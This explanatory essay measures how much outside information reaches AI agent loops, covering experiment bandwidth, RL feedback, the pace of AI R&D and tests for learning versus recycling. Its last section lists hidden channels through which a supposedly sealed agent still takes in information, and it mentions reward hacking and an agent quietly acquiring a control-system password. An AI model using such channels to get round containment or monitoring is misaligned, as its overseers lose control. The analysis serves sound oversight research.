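A hundred agents that each write 50 tokens a second produce 18 million tokens an hour. Suppose they share one piece of equipment that runs one experiment at a time, and each experiment takes five minutes and returns 10 bits that the agents couldn't have predicted. They then receive 120 bits of outside information an hour, or one bit for every 150,000 tokens they write. At 16 bits per token, their own text amounts to 288 million bits an hour, but none of it is outside information.

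Adding another hundred agents would double the text but leave the 120 bits unchanged. A second piece of equipment would raise the total to 240 bits, if the two experiments revealed entirely different things.

Still, 120 bits is a lot if the experiments are well chosen. Zenil and colleagues' task of picking one rule out of 11,250 takes 13.5 bits, which this equipment could supply in ten minutes. If it returned only a pass or a fail, it could supply at most 12 bits an hour, and the same task would take over an hour.

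Each result can add up to 10 bits to the loop's information about what the experiment measures. Unless another channel is open, the loop is then closed with respect to that target for the five minutes until the next result, so its information about the target can only stay the same or fall, by the data processing inequality.

### What happens during the wait

Agents can do a lot of useful work during a closed interval. They can work out what the last result implies, look for errors in their analysis, and find the experiment for which their remaining explanations predict the most different results. They can also plan the next step for every result that could come back. A ten-bit result is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, and a hundred agents write 1.5 million tokens in five minutes, which is enough for a plan of nearly 1,500 tokens for each possibility.

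The same interval is long enough for an agent to corrupt its record of the last result. For example, an agent that continually rewrites a 750-token note saying whether a test passed might get through 20 versions in five minutes. If each rewrite has a 5% chance of reversing the verdict, the final version is right only 56% of the time, and the note carries 0.01 bits of information about the result, down from 1 bit. The agent can easily avoid this by keeping the original test output and rereading it, but agents that work from each other's summaries may not do that.

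The answer to a question can also change before it reaches the agent. If the bridge has a 1% chance each hour of switching between open and closed, a day-old report is right about 81% of the time. For an agent that considered open and closed equally likely, the report held 1 bit of information when written but provides only 0.29 bits when it arrives a day later.

The agents don't have to stop working until the next result arrives. They can spend the five minutes sending messages, changing files or acting on a theory that the result will refute. A slow channel limits how fast a loop can learn about the world, but it doesn't limit how much the loop does.

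### How many bits does a training episode provide?

Reinforcement learning, which lets a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earned a reward, also has limited bandwidth. For comparison, a model pretraining on existing text learns from every token, because it predicts the token and then sees the actual one. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information gained per token at no more than 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. As a rough check, GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters, which hold some 30 trillion bits, and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so it had capacity for about 3 bits per token.

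An episode of reinforcement learning is one complete attempt at a task, and often the only feedback is a pass or a fail at the end. That feedback carries at most 1 bit, even if the attempt runs to 100,000 tokens, while pretraining on the same amount of text would supply about 300,000 bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and calls the method's success puzzling given how little information the feedback carries. Some people conclude that reinforcement learning can only bring out behavior the model already had.

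Even an instant verifier therefore wouldn't help the hundred agents much with long tasks. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, they finish 180 attempts an hour and get at most 180 bits from the verdicts, compared with 120 from the five-minute experiment. Their writing speed then limits them about as much as the laboratory does.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a toy version with 60 training runs, in which a model had to memorize a random number between 1 and N. A model that is shown the number needs one episode, while a model that is told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of episodes that grows in proportion to N. The results fit that prediction. A right-or-wrong reward provides much less information here than the 1 bit usually attributed to it. With 1,000 possible numbers, the first guess provides about 0.01 bits, as it did with the lock,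 and finding the number takes about 500 guesses on average. Feedback of "too high" or "too low" also has two values, but ten guesses are enough because each answer divides the remaining possibilities more evenly.

The low bit count is a correct limit on how much information the reward can carry, but it is a much weaker forecast of how much a model will improve.

One reason is that most of the bits in ordinary training text have nothing to do with the task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example solutions. In reinforcement learning, k pass-or-fail attempts at a problem provide at most k relevant bits, but those bits are cleanly separated from the noise. A model that copies solutions has to absorb their wording too, and the paper suggests that this is why copying works less well when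 only a few parameters can change. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, the size of 26 characters of plain text, and anything a model learns by changing only those parameters must fit in that space.

Small changes can also have large effects on a model that has already learned a great deal. One bit can determine whether it writes in English or French, however long the text, because the bit only has to select an ability the model already has.

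The count also leaves out information the model computes itself. A model may spend 100,000 tokens finding a proof and receive only a verdict from outside. Training on the successful attempt makes every step in it more likely, so the model may find the next proof much faster. Developers can also ask for more detailed feedback, such as a mark for every step.

### Does it matter when the data arrives?

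If outside data is scarce, a developer might wonder whether to use it at once or save it. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a simple model of this. A language model improves by training on the answers that it selects from its own attempts. Its *solver* score U_s is its average uncertainty about a single answer, and its *verifier* score U_v is its uncertainty about the answer it picks out of several. Lower is better in both cases. The difference between the two drives the improvement:

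dU_s/dt = −αE, dU_v/dt = −βE,

where E grows with the gap U_s − U_v, and α is larger than β, so the solver catches up with the verifier. Both scores approach a limit exponentially.

For example, suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6, where lower scores are better. If α is three times as large as β and improvement stops when the gap is zero, the solver improves by 0.6 and the verifier by 0.2, so they meet at 0.4. If the verifier started at 0.5 instead, they would meet at 0.25. In this model, a verifier that starts 0.1 better improves the final result by 0.15.

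Outside data boosts the verifier. To a first approximation, the final scores depend on the total amount of this data and hardly at all on which round it arrives in. Sun and colleagues tested this with two small models on two sets of mathematics problems, using answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, as the outside data. These answers replaced some of each small model's own choices, either starting in the first round of training, spread evenly over the rounds, or starting in the eighth round.

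| Accuracy (%) | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3 | 73.4 | 36.0 | 63.1 |
| Own answers only | 45.1 | 88.5 | 49.2 | 88.7 |
| Outside data early | 46.3 | 88.5 | 53.5 | 88.3 |
| Outside data spread out | 46.6 | 88.4 | 52.7 | 88.2 |
| Outside data late | 45.8 | 88.9 | 51.3 | 87.2 |

The best and worst timing differ by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, and Sun and colleagues conclude that timing makes little difference. The table supports this less well than it first appears. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, outside data brought almost no benefit at any time, because the small models got close to DeepSeek-V3's score of 91% by themselves. Only Llama clearly benefited, on the harder MATH problems, where early data added 4.3 points to what self-training achieved and late data added about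 half as much, 2.2 points. All these scores are also for problems the models trained on.

More importantly for latency, nobody in this experiment used one answer to choose the next question. DeepSeek-V3's answers were a fixed supply that would have been the same whenever they arrived. In research, people often use each result to decide what to test next.

Suppose an engineer can find a fault in a machine with ten tests in a row, where each test has two outcomes and the outcome determines the next test. If the workshop sends back one result a day, the search takes ten days. The engineer could get every result on the first day by ordering all the tests that might be needed, but that means 1,023 tests (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512). More bandwidth can therefore make up for latency, but the number of tests roughly doubles with each additional step. Sometimes no extra tests are needed. For example, ten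 yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of a number work just as well when asked all at once.

### Is slow feedback a bottleneck for AI progress?

Many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

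The survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A growing backlog doesn't show that research has slowed down. If each of the hundred agents proposes one experiment every five minutes, the queue grows by 99 proposals in that time, while the equipment works as fast as before. Codreanu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the waiting hypotheses were any good.

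Even so, experiments limit how much AI can speed up a project. A ten-week project might have four weeks of experiments and six weeks of everything else. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks, a speedup of 2.2. If everything else took no time, the speedup would be only 2.5. Stanford's James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can mostly do some kinds of chemistry, but that animal work is much harder to automate.

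The main reply is that better choices can reduce the number of experiments. If the project needs only two weeks of them, it takes 2.6 weeks in total and the speedup rises to 3.8. A well-chosen experiment can also provide more information. A pass-or-fail test with even odds provides about twelve times as many bits as one with a 1% chance of passing, using the same equipment for the same time. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu et al. treat the design of efficient agents as a matter of which information to seek and which to keep. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, told R&D World that the constraint was shifting from running experiments to choosing them.

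Whether AI can make those choices is less certain. In an interview with Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank hypotheses, but says that someone still has to weigh an easy test of a modest idea against an expensive test of an important one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue.

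Rapid progress would matter most in research on AI itself, where experiments run on chips. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a split between observers who expect automated research to accelerate progress sharply and others who see AI's present role in research as fairly mundane. The first group got some support in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside evaluator, had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, and there was no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

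The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding most relevant to slow feedback.

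A doubling of progress may itself be evidence of a bottleneck. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that better models come from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. For algorithms alone to double overall progress, they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress in turn needs both researchers' labor and experiments. If it depends on the square root of each, labor alone would have to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are found first, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff informally reported. By this estimate, researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress, and experiments account for much of the difference.

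Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives experiments an even bigger role. In the formula he uses, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips that run experiments. Ten times the labor alone multiplies progress by 3.5, while ten times both labor and compute multiplies it by ten. A company whose researchers had become faster would have good reason to pay for more experiments, and counting those extra experiments brings AI's own share of the acceleration below half. METR had ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but training compute is a separate budget from the compute used for experiments.

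Both sides of this dispute are therefore partly right, often about different fields. A company can get information for AI research faster by buying chips, and most of that information is computed anyway, but money can't speed up a mouse's biology. Slow feedback will probably hold back drug discovery for years. It has not prevented AI research from speeding up, however, and we shouldn't rely on it to limit progress there if it still allows progress to double.

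### How much can be inferred from a few bits?

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the assumption behind this comparison, that a mind needs a lot of data to learn a lot. In the story, humanity is a civilization of brilliant people who receive a few pictures from another universe, years apart. They have ample time to think about each picture, and they work out much of the other universe's physics. The senders turn out to be slow, not very bright beings who are running our universe on their computer, and people outwit them before they notice. Yudkowsky means the people in the story to represent a fast AI, with the senders representing real humans. He adds that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as one hypothesis by the third frame.

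Each bit can halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so 120 bits could in principle single out one of about 10³⁶. Zenil and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale with a loop that already had eight digits and needed only about five well-chosen additional ones to identify the hidden rule.

But that loop had a list of 11,250 candidates that included the right one. No computer can check 10³⁶ candidates one by one, so a real reasoner needs some way to consider the plausible ones first, and that usually comes from earlier data. Critics of the apple example, such as the blogger titotal in 2023, also object that the frames don't contain enough information to reach the theory. At the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of one meter, that is about a nanometer, far less than a webcam pixel covers. Yudkowsky claimed only that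 relativity would be under consideration, not that it would be the favorite. But an agent that has to act needs to know which hypothesis is true, and it can't learn that from frames that look the same under both, however long it thinks.

Today's models are also far from ideal reasoners. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that AI has become much better at learning from small amounts of training data, and attributes most of its gains to more and better data. But that argument is about training, and a trained model can apply everything it has learned to each new observation. GPT-5, for example, needed no experiments to suggest ribose for the protein mixture. One short error message can be enough for such an agent to identify which of a thousand known faults a server has.

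## How can one tell whether a loop is learning or recycling?

A loop is learning if it gains fresh information about its target, rather than only recycling what it has. The amount of text it handles doesn't show which it is doing.

### Signs that mislead

A loop can produce new vocabulary, reach internal agreement or avoid collapse without any outside information, as happened in Kong and colleagues' conversations, Zenil and colleagues' self-trained loop and the coin loop with imaginary tosses. One also can't tell from the timing of messages, as on Moltbook, whether they contain anything new.

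Rising confidence isn't a reliable sign of learning either. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, point out that a measure based on falling uncertainty can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the first is right. It then reads a misleading page and changes them to 5%, 90% and 5%. Its uncertainty falls from 1.57 bits to 0.57, which looks like a gain of one bit. But the right answer is now an eighth as probable as before, which is a loss of three bits.

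Good scores can also have other causes. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) describes tests in which models were told their answer was incorrect no matter what they wrote. Because the message never varied, it carried no information about the answer. Yet in one setting, models scored 80.3% on a set of hard science questions with this fake feedback and 79.4% with real comments from a model. Elsewhere, fake feedback lowered scores, by up to 12.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Asking a model to think again can help, but any gain from that is computed information.

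Even a record of searches needs checking. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) audited a system in which one model writes search questions and another learns to answer them. The system labeled some questions "multi-hop", meaning that answering them requires combining several documents. But the first model had written more than 80% of these without searching, and for most of them the answer was already in the passage it started from.

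### Facts the loop could not have had

The most direct check is to ask about things that happened after the loop started, and to put the same questions to a sealed copy with the same weights and files. The score for each question is

log₂ [P(truth, live loop) / P(truth, sealed copy)],

where P is the probability that each gives to the true answer.

The sealed copy is necessary because many new facts are easy to guess. If 5 of a town's 100 bridges have shut since the start, a copy that calls every bridge open is right 95% of the time. A live loop that finds three of the closures is right 98% of the time, so the improvement looks tiny. The formula shows the gain more clearly. If the copy gives a closure a 5% chance and the live loop gives it 90%, the live loop gains 4.2 bits on that one bridge.

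Questions in search benchmarks are rarely about new facts. The models trained in *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) date from 2024 but searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, so they may have already seen many of the answers. With search, the 3-billion-parameter model got 43.0% of answers exactly right, compared with 22.9% for a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning but without search.

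For questions that need several documents, Qian and colleagues use a stricter comparison. They measure how probable the right answer is with all the documents, then subtract the highest probability that any shortcut gives, such as using no documents, a single document, or the results of one search. If one document is enough, the question gets almost no credit.

This kind of check needs an answer key that didn't exist when the loop started. It also misses anything the questions don't cover, so a loop could fail every question about bridges while learning a lot about the town's server.

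### What one document adds

Liang and colleagues measure the value of a single search. They compare the model's confidence in the right answer after reading what it found with its confidence after reading documents from unrelated questions:

gain = log P(right answer | real documents) − average of log P(right answer | random documents).

Dividing both terms by the length of the answer gives a result in nats per token. In one example, the model had to name the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The right answer, Maximilian Wundt, scored −1.82 with the real documents and −3.54 with random ones. The gain of 1.72 means that each token of the name became, on average, about 5.6 times as probable.

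Random documents make a better comparison than no documents, because a longer prompt can change a model's confidence regardless of its content. Using the measure as a training reward gave an average accuracy of 43.0% with the random comparison and 40.3% with the empty one, the same as training without the reward.

The measure works badly for questions the model can already answer. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model found a relevant page that gave the right year, 1889, but also mentioned 1887. The mention of 1887 slightly lowered the model's confidence in 1889, so the good search scored −0.24. Liang and colleagues therefore ignore any score between −0.5 and 0.5.

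A high score also doesn't mean that the agent will keep the information. One agent, asked for the director of the 1994 Best Picture winner, found a page naming Robert Zemeckis, which scored 1.58. But the agent's summary kept only the film's title. It searched again, read who had produced the film, and gave the producer as its answer.

The biggest limitation is that somebody must know the right answer in advance. That works for training on quiz questions, but not for a loop doing research, where the answers aren't yet known. Liang and colleagues also note that their score isn't an information gain in Shannon's sense, because it covers only the right answer and is calculated from the model's own probabilities, which may be inaccurate.

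### Do later searches add anything?

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents*, tracked this kind of gain from one search to the next. They trained small student models to imitate a larger search agent, the teacher. After each of a student's searches, they measured how much the teacher's confidence in the right answer had changed. In 300 runs with about 1,300 turns, the first search accounted for 51.1% of the total change but received only 18.0% of the training signal. The final answer, which adds no new information, received 47.6%.

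Agents still have reason to search more than once. A run had 4.3 turns on average, including the final answer, so about 2.3 later searches accounted for the other 48.9%, or roughly a fifth each. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions that need several documents, where the first three searches had average gains of 0.91, 0.68 and 0.31. On simpler questions, the gain fell from 1.18 for the first search to 0.24 for the second. A later search can also depend on an earlier one. For example, an agent may have to identify Wundt before it can look up his father.

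The 51.1% is a share of absolute changes in the teacher's confidence, so a search that lowers confidence counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

The direction of a change in confidence is harder to interpret after later searches. The final answer was right 87.5% of the time when the first search raised confidence, but only 54.3% of the time when a later search did. Trained versions of the smaller student answered 51% to 62% of this benchmark's questions correctly overall, so a later rise probably predicted very little. A later fall was more informative, since 85.7% of those runs ended with a wrong answer.

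The study's 23.9% figure for misleading evidence is the share of searches that lowered the teacher's confidence even though the training signal favored them. It excludes searches that lowered confidence and that the signal discouraged, so the full share of misleading searches is probably higher. However, "misleading" here only means that confidence fell, and the Eiffel Tower page shows that a good document can cause that.

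Another 19.8% of searches raised confidence even though the signal discouraged them. In total, the signal and the evidence conflicted 43.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they were unrelated. The teacher was therefore poor at judging a search before seeing its results.

### Does the evidence change the next step?

A method that needs no answer key is to hide the evidence and see whether the agent would still have done the same thing. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, take the agent's next thought and search query and calculate

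score = (1/m) × [log P(next step | documents visible) − log P(next step | documents hidden)],

where m is the number of tokens in that step. The documents stay in the prompt, so its length doesn't change, but the model can't use them while the researchers score the step. A score near zero means that the agent would have done much the same without them. Before dividing by length, the average score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's behavior with the documents and without them.

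The method tests the last of the four questions about a channel, whether an input changes what the loop does next. It doesn't test whether the change is useful, as an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model shows:

| What training rewarded | Runs that used supporting evidence | Runs that used irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 18.6% | 12.4% |
| Responding to documents | 43.8% | 31.7% |
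| Both | 55.2% | 10.6% |

A model rewarded for reacting to what it reads also reacts to irrelevant pages. Rewarding right answers mostly fixed this, but that again requires an answer key.

Guo and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 judge whether each run relied mainly on the documents or on what the model already knew. The share of correct answers that relied mainly on the documents was 59.4% with an earlier training method and 70.2% with their own. So even with their method, about three in ten correct answers came mostly from memory, although the agent had searched.

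Masking requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. This version also covers only the latest documents and the next step, so if an agent reads a password today and first uses it next week, today's score could be close to zero.

### Information flow over a whole run

*Transfer entropy* covers longer periods. If Z is the state of the loop and S is the input from a channel, it is

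I(next Z; past S | past Z),

the information that the channel's past provides about the loop's next state beyond what the loop's own past provides. It resembles the test for closure, with the channel in place of the target. *Directed information* adds up this influence over a whole run, each time taking the full history into account.

Ordinary mutual information can't distinguish learning from recycling because it has no direction. If an agent posts its notes on a website, the site and the notes match closely, but the information has flowed from the agent to the site. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), directed information is particularly useful for systems with feedback, such as an agent and its environment. Under its conservation law, the flows in the two directions add up to the total mutual information.

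To estimate these quantities, researchers need many rounds of data and a way to compress each text into a form that a statistical method can handle. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a method for the opposite direction, from an agent's actions to what it later observes. It turns texts into vectors and trains a network to match actions with their real consequences. A similar method might work from channel to loop. But vectors can lose small details, such as the difference between "the bridge reopens on the 4th" and "the bridge reopens on the 14th". The estimate also can't exceed log₂ N bits when the network compares N examples at a time, so the limit is 8 bits for 256 examples.

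A high transfer entropy also doesn't prove that the agent is learning about its target. Suppose an agent that plans deliveries receives the winner of an evenly matched game every hour and copies it into its notes with 90% accuracy. The flow is 0.53 bits an hour, but it doesn't help the agent plan deliveries. A low estimate can mislead too, because one that looks back only 20 rounds will miss an input that the agent uses after 50. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) describes directed information over the full history as the ideal measure for language models, and transfer entropy over a limited window as the version people can calculate.

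Trends can also make unrelated data look connected. Researchers often check an estimate of information flow by shuffling the channel's history and recalculating, because the estimate should drop if the flow was real. But if fuel prices rise all month while the agent, for unrelated reasons, writes longer and longer notes, shuffling removes the price trend, and the estimate can drop even though the prices had no effect on the notes' length. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns this failure among agents that are still learning.

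### New and learnable

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a test in 2024 that needs only the loop's output and an observer who tries to predict it. They call a system open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if, after the observer has studied a fixed number of items, the prediction error keeps growing for items further in the future. It is learnable if the error on any given item shrinks as the observer studies more items.

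Both conditions are necessary. A loop that has settled on "always heads" is perfectly predictable, so it isn't novel. A stream of fair coin tosses isn't learnable, because studying past tosses doesn't help the observer predict the next ones. To an ordinary chess player, AlphaZero's successive versions would be both novel and learnable while they were improving.

The test distinguishes learning from noise and repetition, but it doesn't show whether information came from outside the loop or was computed within it. AlphaZero, for example, received no outside information. The test also doesn't specify what the loop should learn, and its result depends on the observer, since a careless one might find everything new.

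### Four versions of the same run

All these measures have gaps, so the most practical test is to start several copies of a loop from the same state, give each a different version of the channel, and compare how they do on questions they haven't seen.

Suppose a group of agents uses a town's road service, and the test is to say which of 400 roads are open. Half of them are shut. The numbers here are invented:

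| Channel | What the agents receive | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Live | The service's current reports | 84% |
| Recorded | Last month's reports | 68% |
| Shuffled | Current reports with the road names swapped | 49% |
| None | Nothing | 57% |

The sealed group, which has no channel, does a little better than guessing, perhaps because its agents know which roads tend to flood. Old reports add 11 points, so some closures are long-lasting. Current reports, which the live group receives, add another 16. The live group's answers carry about 0.37 bits of information per road, and the sealed group's carry about 0.01.

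The shuffled reports have the same length, format and timing as the live ones, but they attach the right facts to the wrong roads. If the live group had done better only because regular messages prompted the agents to reason more, the shuffled group should have done just as well. It did worse than the group that received no reports, which suggests that the agents relied on the reports' content.

This test can still produce a false positive. Suppose the answer key comes from a website where one of the agents has been posting its own guesses. The live group reads the posts and matches the key on 84% of the roads, while the sealed group can't read them and matches on 57%. But a driver who checks the roads finds that the live group is right about only 57% of them. The loop has recycled its own guesses, but its higher score looks like learning. The answer key must therefore come from a source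 the loop can't write to.

The test can also give a false negative. Suppose the live channel contains nothing useful about roads, but one message includes the password to the road service's control system. Both groups score 57%. Even if the password were one of the 400 questions, it would add only a quarter of a percentage point, while chance moves each group's score by about 2.5 points, so an average over many facts is a poor way to detect a single important one. A safety check would need to search the loop's files for specific items, or test directly whether the agents can do something they couldn't do before.

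### Real and shuffled results

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran parts of this comparison in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. They had models look for genes that affect a particular property of human cells. In each of five rounds, a model chose 128 genes from more than 18,000 and received their results from an existing dataset. In the control runs, they randomly reassigned the results to the wrong genes.

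Shuffling the results made no difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found an average total of 265 relevant genes across five datasets with real results and 270 with shuffled ones. On one dataset it found 59, where random choice would have found about 23, so it clearly knew some biology, but it didn't learn from the experiments. The results did contain something to learn, since standard statistical methods used them to beat the smaller models on most datasets.

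Results differ for newer models. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports that removing the results lowered the performance of every language model tested on a similar task, though a system trained specifically to use such feedback did better. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) found no detectable advantage from giving a model feedback over six rounds instead of asking it for one recommendation, though this doesn't prove the two are equally good.

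*ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-6 Astra responds to changes in its records. The model received eight past results from a machine learning project, ran three new experiments, and submitted its best setup. With accurate records, the final score averaged 0.618. When the researchers swapped the scores between setups, the average fell to 0.359, even though the model still ran three new experiments. Moving each setup and its score together to another place in the list made almost no difference (0.617), so the model was responding to which score belonged to which setup.

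In a debugging task, swapped scores changed the agent's first choice of patch 60% of the time but its final choice only 17% of the time. Fresh test results apparently undid most of the effect.

A model can react strongly to swapped records even when accurate records help it little. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, swapping scores changed most of the model's decisions, but having any records at all raised the average result only from 0.669 to about 0.673. The test therefore needs a group with no input as well as a shuffled one.

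Models can also respond differently to identical input. Xu and colleagues therefore ran every version twice and measured how often two runs of the same version disagreed. They subtracted that rate from the rate of disagreement between different versions. If the live and shuffled versions disagree 80% of the time, but two live runs disagree 20% of the time and so do two shuffled runs, the effect of shuffling is 60 percentage points.

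Poor results with live input also don't prove that the input carries no new information. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models given several rounds of high-quality feedback still repeatedly leveled off below what they should have been able to reach.

### From five searches to long runs

Most of this evidence comes from short tasks:

| Study | What it compared | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Real and random documents | At most 5 searches |
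| Guo and colleagues | Visible and hidden documents | At most 5 turns |
| Li and colleagues | Confidence before and after each search | About 4 turns on average |
| Gupta and colleagues | Real and shuffled results | 5 rounds |
| Xu and colleagues | Accurate and swapped records | 3 new experiments |

Nobody seems to have published all four versions of a run that lasted days. Among longer tests, *EdgeBench* comes closest, comparing one long run with several short ones. But the agent in the long run also kept its own code and notes, so the comparison doesn't show how much it learned from feedback and how much it worked out alone. Kong and colleagues' test with unrelated text was also long, but its agents had no target.

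Long runs are harder to compare because small differences grow. After a few hours, the live agents may be asking about one bridge while the recording contains answers about another. A poor result would then be due as much to this mismatch as to the age of the information.

One way around this is to save the state of a long run at regular intervals and restart the four versions from each saved point for only a few rounds. This follows the definition of closure closely, since it tests whether changing the input while holding the present state fixed changes what comes next. It would still miss an input that takes a week to have an effect. To detect such inputs, one could give the saved files to a separate model and check whether it can answer new questions about the target that it couldn't answer from a sealed copy's files.

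## Can an agent with broad tool access be a closed system?

Comparing a live agent with a sealed copy only works if someone can seal the copy. The coin loop is easy to seal because it receives nothing once the coin is gone. But many agents now have a shell for running commands, a browser, a file store, a memory that lasts between sessions, and messages from other agents. Suppose the agent that plans the van's deliveries has all five, and the target is whether the bridge is open.

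### Everything that can change the next step

| Input | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shell output | A command lists the orders on the shop's server | How busy the shop is |
| Web pages | The council posts a notice | That the bridge is shut |
| File store | The shopkeeper edits the customer list | Who has moved |
| Memory | The agent rereads a note from last week's browsing | What the council's website reported then |
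| Messages | Another agent reports a late van | Traffic, or only that agent's guess |
| Error messages | A map service rejects a route over the bridge | That the service lists the bridge as shut |
| Timestamps | The detour map changed at 6 a.m. | That somebody had a reason to change it |
| Shared caches | The detour map loads at once because another agent has just fetched it | That somebody else is planning a detour |
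| Updated packages | New routing software leaves out a road | What its developers learned about the road |
| Resource limits | The system stops a program that uses too much memory | How much memory the machine can spare |
| Traces of other runs | An earlier run left a folder called "bridge detour" | That an earlier agent needed one |
| Silence | The depot usually confirms by noon, but not today | That something may be wrong |

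The company that hosts the model can also change the agent's behavior, for example by switching to a newer version.

Silence is easy to overlook as a source of information because nothing arrives. Suppose the bridge is shut on 5% of days, and the depot fails to confirm by noon on 90% of those days but on only 5% of the others. If the depot hasn't confirmed by noon, the chance that the bridge is shut rises from 5% to 49%.

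Less obvious inputs, such as resource limits, can have measurable effects. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted the same tasks under six resource settings. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Fewer crashes explain only part of this, since most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Generous limits also let the agent use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

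Updated packages can reveal more. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding company Cursor, describes an agent that had to repair a bug from 2019. The agent tried to reproduce the bug in its installed copy of the program, which was newer than the original fix. The bug didn't appear, so the agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and searched for the fix.

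### "Some channel always exists"

An agent with broad tool access is never physically closed, because nobody can cut off every input. It needs electricity and a processor to run, and somebody can always switch it off.

In thermodynamics, an isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, a closed system exchanges only energy, and an open system exchanges both. A pot with a tight lid on a hot stove is closed but not isolated. An agent on a working computer is never isolated either, but it can still be closed with respect to a target. Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "closed". For example, the 2021 paper *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* calls a system closed only if it doesn't interact with its environment at all during a stated period, which in thermodynamics would make it isolated.

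An agent can receive input from outside without learning anything about the target. Suppose the target is whether a bridge is open. If the machine's memory limit is the same whether the bridge is open or shut, the agent learns nothing about the bridge by reaching that limit.

But as with the two-part key, an input that looks irrelevant can become informative when combined with what the agent already has. If the bridge opens for ships at fixed times and the agent has the timetable, it can tell from a clock when vans can't cross.

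People who say that agents are never closed systems are also right to worry about small channels. Whether the bridge is open is at most one bit of information, so a channel that carries one bit a day could be enough to report it.

### Closed to one target, for a limited time

A second answer is that an agent can be closed with respect to a particular target for a particular period. For example, someone could limit its tools to an offline Python interpreter and a fixed collection of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides a collection of 100,195 web documents for testing search agents, and *CORE* (2026) uses it along with a copy of the English Wikipedia from November 1, 2023. If the model's training also ended in 2023, an agent with only that copy of Wikipedia could search it for a month without learning whether a bridge shut in 2026.

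The agent could still learn a lot from the collection. Whether that counts as outside information depends on whether we count the documents as part of the loop, as with the rules of chess. That choice makes no difference for last week's bridge closure.

A closed agent can still have information it gathered before it was closed. If the agent read the council's notice on Sunday, sealing it on Monday leaves that fact in its files.

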